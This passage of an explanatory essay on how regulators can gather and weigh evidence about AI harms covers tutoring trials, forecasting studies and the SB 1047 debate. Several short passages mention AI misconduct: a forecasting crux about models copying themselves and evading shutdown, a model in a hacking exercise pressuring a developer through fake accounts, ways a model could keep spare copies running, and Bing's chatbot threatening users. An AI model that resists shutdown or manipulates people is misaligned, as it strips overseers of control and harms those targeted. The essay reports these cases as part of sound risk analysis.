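Neither version of the chatbot improved exam results, and the plain one made them worse, yet a school that judged by practice scores would have adopted both. Practice scores failed as a proxy, much as suppressed heartbeats had.

The researchers think students used the chatbot as a crutch, and The Hechinger Report notes that many just asked for the answer. The plain chatbot solved only half of the problems correctly, while the tutor version had the correct solutions built in. Some of the harm may therefore have come from an old model's mistakes, which newer models would make less often. The exam also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't directly measure what the students would remember a year later.

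Other trials do not show a loss when the help ends. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for a paid exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from ahead of 50% of the others to ahead of about 59%. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own, which is the opposite of what the crutch explanation predicts.

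### Two trials with opposite results

Two larger randomized trials from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Google DeepMind reported in June that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons in which pupils used its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. In October the Maryland researchers reported that access to an AI tutor lowered university students' final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

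The Maryland trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, covered 2,379 students. The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add the tutor to their course websites. The loss of 0.37 comes from comparing classes in exactly the same course. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29 and not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

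Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students who had access to the tutor ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Suppose usage was similar in the courses behind the 0.37 figure and the tutor harmed only the students who used it. The average user would then have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to drop a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A loss that large is not believable for a chatbot that many of them tried once.

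Something other than direct use must explain most of the difference. Instructors may have changed how they taught once a tutor was available. Chance is another possible explanation, because the trial randomly assigned 30 instructors rather than 2,379 individual students. A few strict graders among the 15 instructors with the tutor could have lowered many grades. Most instructors also left the tool in a mode that gives direct answers, and only two ended the term with its tutoring mode on. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI tutoring, but it does show that students may ignore an optional tool.

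The Sierra Leone result also has limits. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, the stronger students gained most, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gains last. The trials differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the outcome measured and whether a teacher led the sessions, so both results could be correct for the conditions tested. Stanford SCALE, a research group that reviews the evidence on AI in schools, counted 52 causal studies in November 2026, up from 20 in March, and still considered the evidence sparse. A regulator could require each future trial to test students without AI several months after the lessons end. Enough trials of that kind would show which early results predict lasting ones.

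### Building a comparison into the release

A regulator can also measure the real outcome and avoid some of the delay by setting up the comparison when the product comes out, instead of years later when people have begun to worry. One way is staggered release, in which regions get the product at different times, in random order.

Suppose half of a country's regions get an AI tutor in 2027 and the others in 2029. By 2029 the exam pass rate has risen from 60% to 63% in the first group and from 58% to 64% in the group still waiting. The estimated effect is

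(63 − 60) − (64 − 58) = −3 percentage points

An official who looked only at the regions with the tutor would see rising results and might credit the tutor. The regions still waiting for the tutor show that results would probably have risen more without it. The regulator could then keep the tutor out of those regions, especially if it had set a stopping rule, which is a condition fixed in advance for halting the release.

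Staggered release can reveal very slow effects if the difference in exposure between the groups lasts. From 1986, health workers in The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine for babies to one area after another, in random order, over about four years. They hoped to prevent liver cancer, which usually appears decades later. Researchers could keep comparing children who had been offered the vaccine as babies with those who had missed it, because most of those who missed it remained unvaccinated. By contrast, pupils in a region that gets an AI tutor late can start using it the day it arrives. If one region gets the tutor two years before another, researchers have only those two years to compare pupils who have it with pupils who don't. After that, they can only compare pupils who have used it for different lengths of time, such as five years and three, and the difference in effect may be too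 small to detect.

Keeping a group without the product for longer would solve this. Internet companies often withhold a new feature from a small random share of users for months to measure its effect, and a regulator could ask an AI developer to withhold its tutor from some randomly chosen schools for several years. Those schools would lose out if the tutor proved beneficial. The bigger practical problem is that their pupils could still use another company's chatbot at home, so the comparison group would not be free of AI.

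If AI affects only the people who use it, the difference a trial measures between its two groups is the true effect multiplied by the gap in use between them. The table shows how many pupils a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, if it assigned pupils individually at random.

| Use AI in the group with access | Use AI in the group without | Measured effect | Pupils per group |
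|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 390 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.03 | 17,400 |

When most of the comparison group finds AI elsewhere, the trial needs about 44 times as many pupils. The Maryland trial probably had this problem, since students in both groups could open ChatGPT in another window. Banning AI in the comparison group would discourage some people from joining, as happened in METR's trial of programmers. If teachers rewrite their lessons around AI, or employers stop hiring for skills that AI has replaced, this will also affect pupils who never use AI, and the comparison will miss those effects.

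A third option is to follow people who began using AI early. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so some pupils have already used chatbots for four years, and researchers could look at their results now. But early users chose to start, so they may differ from other pupils in ways that affect their results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less. Their motivation, rather than the tutor, may explain the difference. Researchers can adjust for earlier grades and family income, but not easily for motivation. As AI use becomes nearly universal, they will also have fewer non-users to compare with, and those who remain will be increasingly unusual.

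Long studies of early users can still be informative if the risk claim is about a way of using AI that persists from one model to the next. By 2030 few people will care how GPT-4o affected learning, but schools will probably still be deciding whether an AI tutor should give answers or only hints. A study could randomly assign pupils to either kind of tutor and update the underlying model every year. No pupil would have to give up AI, but the study could not show whether pupils would have learned more without it.

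A regulator can learn that only by acting before a product is widely available. Maryland's provost asked for the trial before the university offered its tutor to all 40,000 students, when 15 instructors could go without it for a term with little disruption. The same request five years later would mean taking away a tool that students and instructors had built their work around.

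## Forecasts and joint tests by people who disagree

A trial can change minds only if people accept that its result answers the question they were arguing about. For instance, a critic of AI tutors can cite the lower grades in the Maryland trial, and a supporter can reply that few students opened the tutor. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to prevent such disputes by designing a test together and agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean. The opponents themselves say what would change their minds, whereas a science court would leave the verdict to outside judges.

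*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) argues that science treats researchers as promoters of their own theories and rarely, if ever, requires them to resolve contradictory claims. But such collaboration can work. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, and in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness leveled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. More recently, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether language models can help opponents by organizing the debate and proposing experiments (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

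Kahneman and Killingsworth had data on tens of thousands of people, but nobody has such data on whether AI will destroy humanity. People who disagree about that can only look for a crux, which is a question about an earlier event where the answer would change the mind of at least one side.

### An eight-week search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records of accurate prediction, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.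 The institute found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four more on which they spent about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and, if it was, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

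The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would. But the skeptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this movement came from the news rather than the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said the political response was better than they had expected.

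An earlier tournament ended in much the same way. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

The 2023 participants disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that at least one of several AI disasters would happen within the next 1,000 years. These disasters included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But for the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. The median forecast for when AI would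 displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

Skeptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while the concerned group listed the many things that would have to go right for people to survive. Even so, the two sides may be closer on policy than their forecasts suggest, as one skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

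### How to score a crux

The crux that most narrowed the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| Forecast | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
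|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael has a 31.5% chance of moving up by 7.6 percentage points and a 68.5% chance of moving down by 3.5. The expected size of the change is therefore

0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 ≈ 4.8 percentage points

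The expected direction of the change is zero, because the two conditional forecasts average back to the starting belief:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

Yael's possible forecasts after hearing from the testers, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each one is, must average to Yael's forecast today. If Yael expected them to average 25%, Yael would already have reason to forecast 25%. The researchers used this rule to calculate the last row of the table, which they had not asked participants to estimate.

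During the study, one skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million, but then estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic realized that a forecast they expected to raise was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The rule also limits how likely a skeptic can consider a large rise in their own estimate. Someone who starts at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

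To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how much better a person expects to predict the catastrophe after learning the answer. They use logarithms, which give more weight to changes among very small probabilities. If C is a yes answer to the crux and U is the catastrophe, the score is

P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

where D[q, p] = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p. With base-10 logarithms, Yael's score is 0.0032. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.23, so the testers' answer is worth about 1.4% of a perfect one. Some participants had better cruxes than this. The median participant's most informative question was worth 5.3% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

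### Why moving one side can be enough

Blake barely moves whatever the testers find, yet the crux should still bring the pair closer. They are now 22.7 points apart. If the testers find the dangerous abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes more worried. If they don't, it shrinks to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the crux into a single figure of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of

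0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points

This is about one point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. The reduction comes from the more likely outcome, in which years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing and Yael worries less.

The expected gap shrinks only because Yael and Blake expect different results. If we use Yael's 31.5% probability for the crux, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's forecasts after each possible answer average to Yael's current forecast. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. If both gave the crux the same probability, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer. A regulator choosing a test to settle a dispute should therefore look for a result that the two sides predict differently, not just a subject that both consider important.

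A crux can also widen a disagreement. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the danger. Riley, a concerned participant, would have lowered his or her forecast from 30% to 15% if they did and raised it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic with a forecast near zero, would not have changed hers. Both thought it unlikely that the researchers would change their minds, so the expected gap between them grew from 30 percentage points to about 33.

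Each side mostly trusted people like itself. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether the alignment researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic would have learned nothing from the alignment researchers changing their minds. A test that depends on the judgment of one side's experts is therefore unlikely to persuade the other side.

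Several topics that feature heavily in public debate did not work as cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, if AI divided Democrats and Republicans, or if the government required tests before release.

Better questions are possible, but they take work. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions based on the events those people said would change their minds. Eight superforecasters made forecasts on all 75. McCaslin and colleagues compared a subset of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and found that those resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative. Yet the best question in the whole comparison was only 6.3% as informative as a perfect answer, and a regulator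 would not want to wait for its result, because it asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37% for an existential catastrophe after spending ten minutes considering what they would believe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When they spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting forecast. They tended to say that new AI policies would not affect their forecasts much, but several lowered their forecasts during the study because governments had begun to pay attention.

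### Cruxes that have come due

Most of the 2023 cruxes stay open until 2030, but at least one is already settled. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize Problem. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 met the condition more than three years early, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November.

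Neither side had expected it to matter much whether AI solved such a problem. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it did not, so success would have made that group slightly less worried. People who had made these forecasts could not now say that the proofs settle the argument.

Another question shows how hard it is to write a crux that nobody can dispute later. The question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system sought power, for example by hacking or by manipulating people on its own initiative. The skeptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. In the AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. A concerned participant could call that manipulation, while a skeptic could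 reply that the testers had told the model to hack. Even if both sides agreed that the behavior counted, the developer would also have to have tried to disable or destroy the system in response.

The METR question may cause similar disputes by 2030. A model can evade being switched off by keeping spare copies running with several cloud companies or by breaking into guarded data centers, which is far harder. If testers disagree about whether a model qualifies, a panel will go by what most of them concluded. Blake and Yael would do better to agree now on which feats count.

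### Predicting the Active Site trial

Forecasts are easier to judge when a trial will soon produce the answer. Before the results of Active Site's trial of novices in a biology laboratory were published, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

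| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected five times as many people to succeed with AI as actually did. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, but the groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant.

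The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. They then imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. They had therefore said in advance how the trial's result would change their estimate of the outbreak risk.

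Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the real result. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. This is a much better outcome than the eight weeks of debate produced, because people with very different views treated the same result as relevant, and most of those who changed their estimates moved in the same direction.

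The trial still could not have settled how large the risk is. Before it, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Even the imagined result in which half the novices succeeded would have raised the median only about fourfold. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and some may have moved toward the group's view. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had not started with a very different view of the danger; their initial median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%.

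After their mistake, the forecasters became cautious about future models. They expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. A repeat would show whether they had overcorrected.

### A capability that arrived early

In another survey, experts made the opposite mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers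 then tested the models and found that AI had already reached it, with OpenAI's o3 doing so by April 2025.

By their own account, then, the experts should have put the risk at 1.5%. But the 77 forecasters the institute surveyed later that year gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak. The panels and the definitions of the outbreak differed, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's score. People may also overstate how much a piece of news will alarm them. A regulator who collects conditional forecasts should ask the same people again when the condition comes true.

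The 2025 panel also estimated the effect of remedies, which regulators need evidence about too. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% with safeguards against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These are still guesses, since nobody has observed either situation.

Other forecasts also underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, specialists in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

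Forecasters expected AI to reach the virology test threshold later than it did, and they overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI's help. No single correction would fix both errors. An official who assumed that experts always underestimate AI would have raised the 27% forecast for novice success, making it less accurate, and one who concluded from the trial that experts exaggerate would have made the same mistake with the virology forecast by moving it beyond 2030.

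A regulator can avoid depending on either forecast by tying a rule to a measurement. A safeguard requirement set to begin in 2030, when experts expected the capability, would have come about five years late, while one that took effect when a model passed the virology test would have been on time. Forecasts would still help the regulator decide which tests to build first and what to do when a model passes one.

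### Why short-term skill may not carry over

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the superforecasters' refusal to change their views was itself strong evidence. The reader wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that such an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record.

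That argument depends on whether the record applies. In one well-known forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and most research on such forecasts covers political events up to two years ahead. On some questions, experts' 25-year forecasts have beaten simple extrapolation, but they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts. Nobody has checked forecasts of unprecedented events 75 years away. Superforecasters usually find similar cases and count how often they ended in a given way, but the two sides in the 2023 study disagreed about which cases were similar. Skeptics compared AI to earlier technologies, which mostly changed the world slowly, while the concerned group compared it to the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out.

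Better short-term forecasts would not necessarily show whom to trust. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. But someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come late would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

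Rare events cause the same problem even over short periods. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Each year without one favors the lower figure, but only by a factor of about 1.012 (0.997 divided by 0.985). It would take nearly 250 years without a major epidemic to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. These predictions can be scored now, which gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about a question that will not resolve in their lifetimes. However, if the whole group shares a mistaken assumption, the best-scoring forecasts will reflect it too.

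A regulator could instead ask forecasters about hundreds of events that are unlikely to happen within the next year. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events should see about five happen, and 15 would be clear evidence that their small probabilities are too low. Passing this test would make a forecaster's 1% more believable for ordinary accidents and cyberattacks, but it would not show whether their 1% for an AI catastrophe deserves the same trust.

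## How much evidence to require before acting

The forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial gave very different estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. A regulator may not need to know who is right, depending on what it could do about the risk, how much that would cost and how much good it would do.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability of a harm, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

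p × L × s > C

so the lowest probability that justifies it is C / (L × s).

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the safeguard would prevent half of that loss. The threshold is then 5 / (10,000 × 0.5) = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The threshold is so low because missing a real harm is far more expensive than acting on a false alarm. A false alarm wastes $5 billion. A missed harm costs the $5 trillion that the safeguard would have saved, minus the $5 billion the regulator didn't spend, which is 999 times as much. A regulator who demanded proof that the catastrophe was more likely than not would set the threshold 500 times too high. Researchers usually ask for 95% confidence by convention, and nobody derived that figure from the costs of being wrong about AI.

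The threshold also shows which disputes a regulator needs to settle. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Expert at 0.3% | Expert at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| $50 billion | 1% | Do not act | Act |
| $100 billion | 2% | Do not act | Do not act |

The experts' disagreement affects the decision only for the $50 billion measure. For the other two measures, the regulator can follow the experts' shared recommendation, unless new evidence could plausibly move both experts across the threshold.

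People who agree about the danger can still disagree about the remedy. If the $5 billion safeguard would prevent only 5% of the loss instead of half, the threshold for acting rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the two experts no longer agree. A trial of the safeguard might then be more useful than another estimate of the risk.

The rule depends on the quality of its inputs, and some are easier to document than others. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. A company can show a regulator its bill for a safeguard, but nobody can produce a bill for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

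### When waiting beats deciding

The threshold rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which a regulator often has. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this option has a value of its own when one of the choices is permanent. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can preserve the land this year and still build on it next year, but can't undo the development once it is built.

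Publishing an AI model's weights is similarly permanent. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the model is safe, publication will bring $20 billion in benefits, including $2 billion in the first year. If it is dangerous, publication will cause a net loss of $100 billion. A one-year trial would show whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
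|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$20 billion | −$100 billion | $8 billion |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial, then publish only if safe | +$18 billion | 0 | $16.2 billion |

A regulator who considered only the two permanent choices would allow publication. Waiting for the trial is worth about twice as much.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as the gain from the information itself. If B is the benefit from the second period onward, then

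option value = E[max B] − max E[B]

The first term is the average result if the owner learns the facts and then makes the better choice. The second is the result if the owner has to choose using averages. Delaying publication for a year without learning anything would be worth $6.2 billion (0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 100), so the option value is $10 billion. The option value can never be negative, because nobody has to use the information.

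Waiting also has a cost, and publishing now would be better if more than about $11 billion of the $20 billion came in the first year. A trial that never raised a false alarm would still need to catch at least 18% of dangerous models to justify the delay. The single AI agent in Anthropic's auditing experiment, at 13%, would not be good enough.

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting. If no feasible test would provide evidence about a claim, as with some claims about extinction, a year's delay in this example would lose $1.8 billion and teach the regulator nothing. The regulator would have to use the threshold instead.

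*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to insert a fixed period of safety research into AI development. There are reasons to wait, since stronger models may make research more productive and early findings may stop applying as models change. If half of what researchers know becomes useless with each step up in capability, only an eighth is still useful after three steps. But research done late leaves the earlier models unprotected. The paper finds that doing the research first is best if research is equally productive throughout and its findings never go out of date. The Active Site trial's findings went out of date quickly, which suggests that the second condition often fails.

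### Delaying a release or delaying a rule

If the company in the example had kept the model on its own servers, it could have released it immediately, run the trial at the same time, and switched the model off if the trial found a danger. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm before withdrawal, instead of $100 billion in all, the expected value of immediate release is $17 billion (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10), which is more than the value of waiting. The same evidence therefore supports releasing the hosted model now and delaying publication of its weights. Waiting becomes better if the harm before withdrawal would exceed $18 billion, as it might if a single user could learn from the model how to start an epidemic.

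Withholding a model's weights helps only if it delays the people a regulator is worried about. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model, while volunteers who maintain widely used software may be able to do neither. In the paper's main example, these attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 61% of the attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders.

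Those rates are assumptions, not measurements, and they leave out casual criminals, who would have little chance of finding a substitute and would gain most from publication. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to publication with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The results depend heavily on the range of values he allows. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what a regulator should estimate than for choosing a policy. The most important estimate is how soon each group would get an equivalent system anyway.

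Rules can be irreversible as well. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagines a pollution policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of pollution in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years everyone will learn whether it will do $10 or $30 a year from then on. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favors adopting the policy now, with a net gain of $500 million. But waiting ten years, and adopting the policy only if the damage is $30, raises the net gain by another $87 million, because there is an even chance that society will never have to spend the $2 billion.

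Small changes reverse this result. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. With Pindyck's original figures, acting now would also be better if repealing the policy could recover more than about three-quarters of its cost. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If the future damage could be either zero or $40 a ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million, because society would have more reason to regret the spending if the damage turned out to be zero.

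An uncertain danger is therefore not always a reason to regulate early. The argument supports delaying a release when nobody can undo it and a useful trial will soon have results, and delaying a rule when companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance and people can repair the harm. The economist Charles Sims notes that the irreversible costs of a policy, including political inflexibility, often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. A legislature can reduce that inflexibility by giving an AI rule an expiry date, though companies would still lose what they had already spent.

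Some evidence comes only from using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by waiting and by expanding, but cannot reverse an expansion if the evidence turns out to be bad. The company may care less about the harm than society does. The paper proves that a cap on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company wants or how it learns. Utah's prescribing pilot, with its staged supervision, has a similar structure. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the expansion and enforce the cap, which is realistic for prescriptions but much harder for model weights that anyone can download.

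### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and undergo outside audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Newsom wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models.

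That year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors made a more careful version of the argument, writing that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence. They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology. A rule on AI can remove only this part of the risk in the threshold formula. If an attacker could get the same instructions from a search engine, blocking the AI from giving them prevents little harm.

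Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or received money from the companies they study.

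Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they do it (process regulation). In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

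The threshold formula supports this distinction. Suppose the best current estimate of a risk is 0.05%, half the threshold for the $5 billion safeguard. A reporting rule would cost $100 million, and there is a 10% chance that the reports would raise the estimate to 0.4%. At 0.4%, the safeguard would prevent $20 billion in expected losses and cost $5 billion, a net gain of $15 billion. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $1.5 billion, 15 times the cost of the reporting rule, so collecting more evidence is justified even though the current evidence is too weak to justify the safeguard.

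The same calculation limits the argument, because a report that could not change any decision is worth nothing, however little it costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many systems "practically negligible", but they do not estimate what all 15 requirements would cost together. They also respond to the objection that process rules will lead to stricter ones, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer if officials read the evidence fairly.

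They also allege that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The resemblance they point out between Lofgren's letter and earlier statements against regulating tobacco and fossil fuels does not show this either, because people use similar words to stall action on a real danger and to resist a false alarm. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, sides with the critics but concedes that the tobacco comparison has limits, because some AI leaders draw attention to the risks of their own products. She adds that they may do so to gain influence over regulation.

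By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a new article in *Science* that does list company ties. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about that article, Bommasani says policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The proposals include more transparency from companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for independent testers, and they overlap heavily with the critics' list. Two months later Newsom signed SB 53, which has reporting duties like those in the vetoed bill but does not bar the release of dangerous models.

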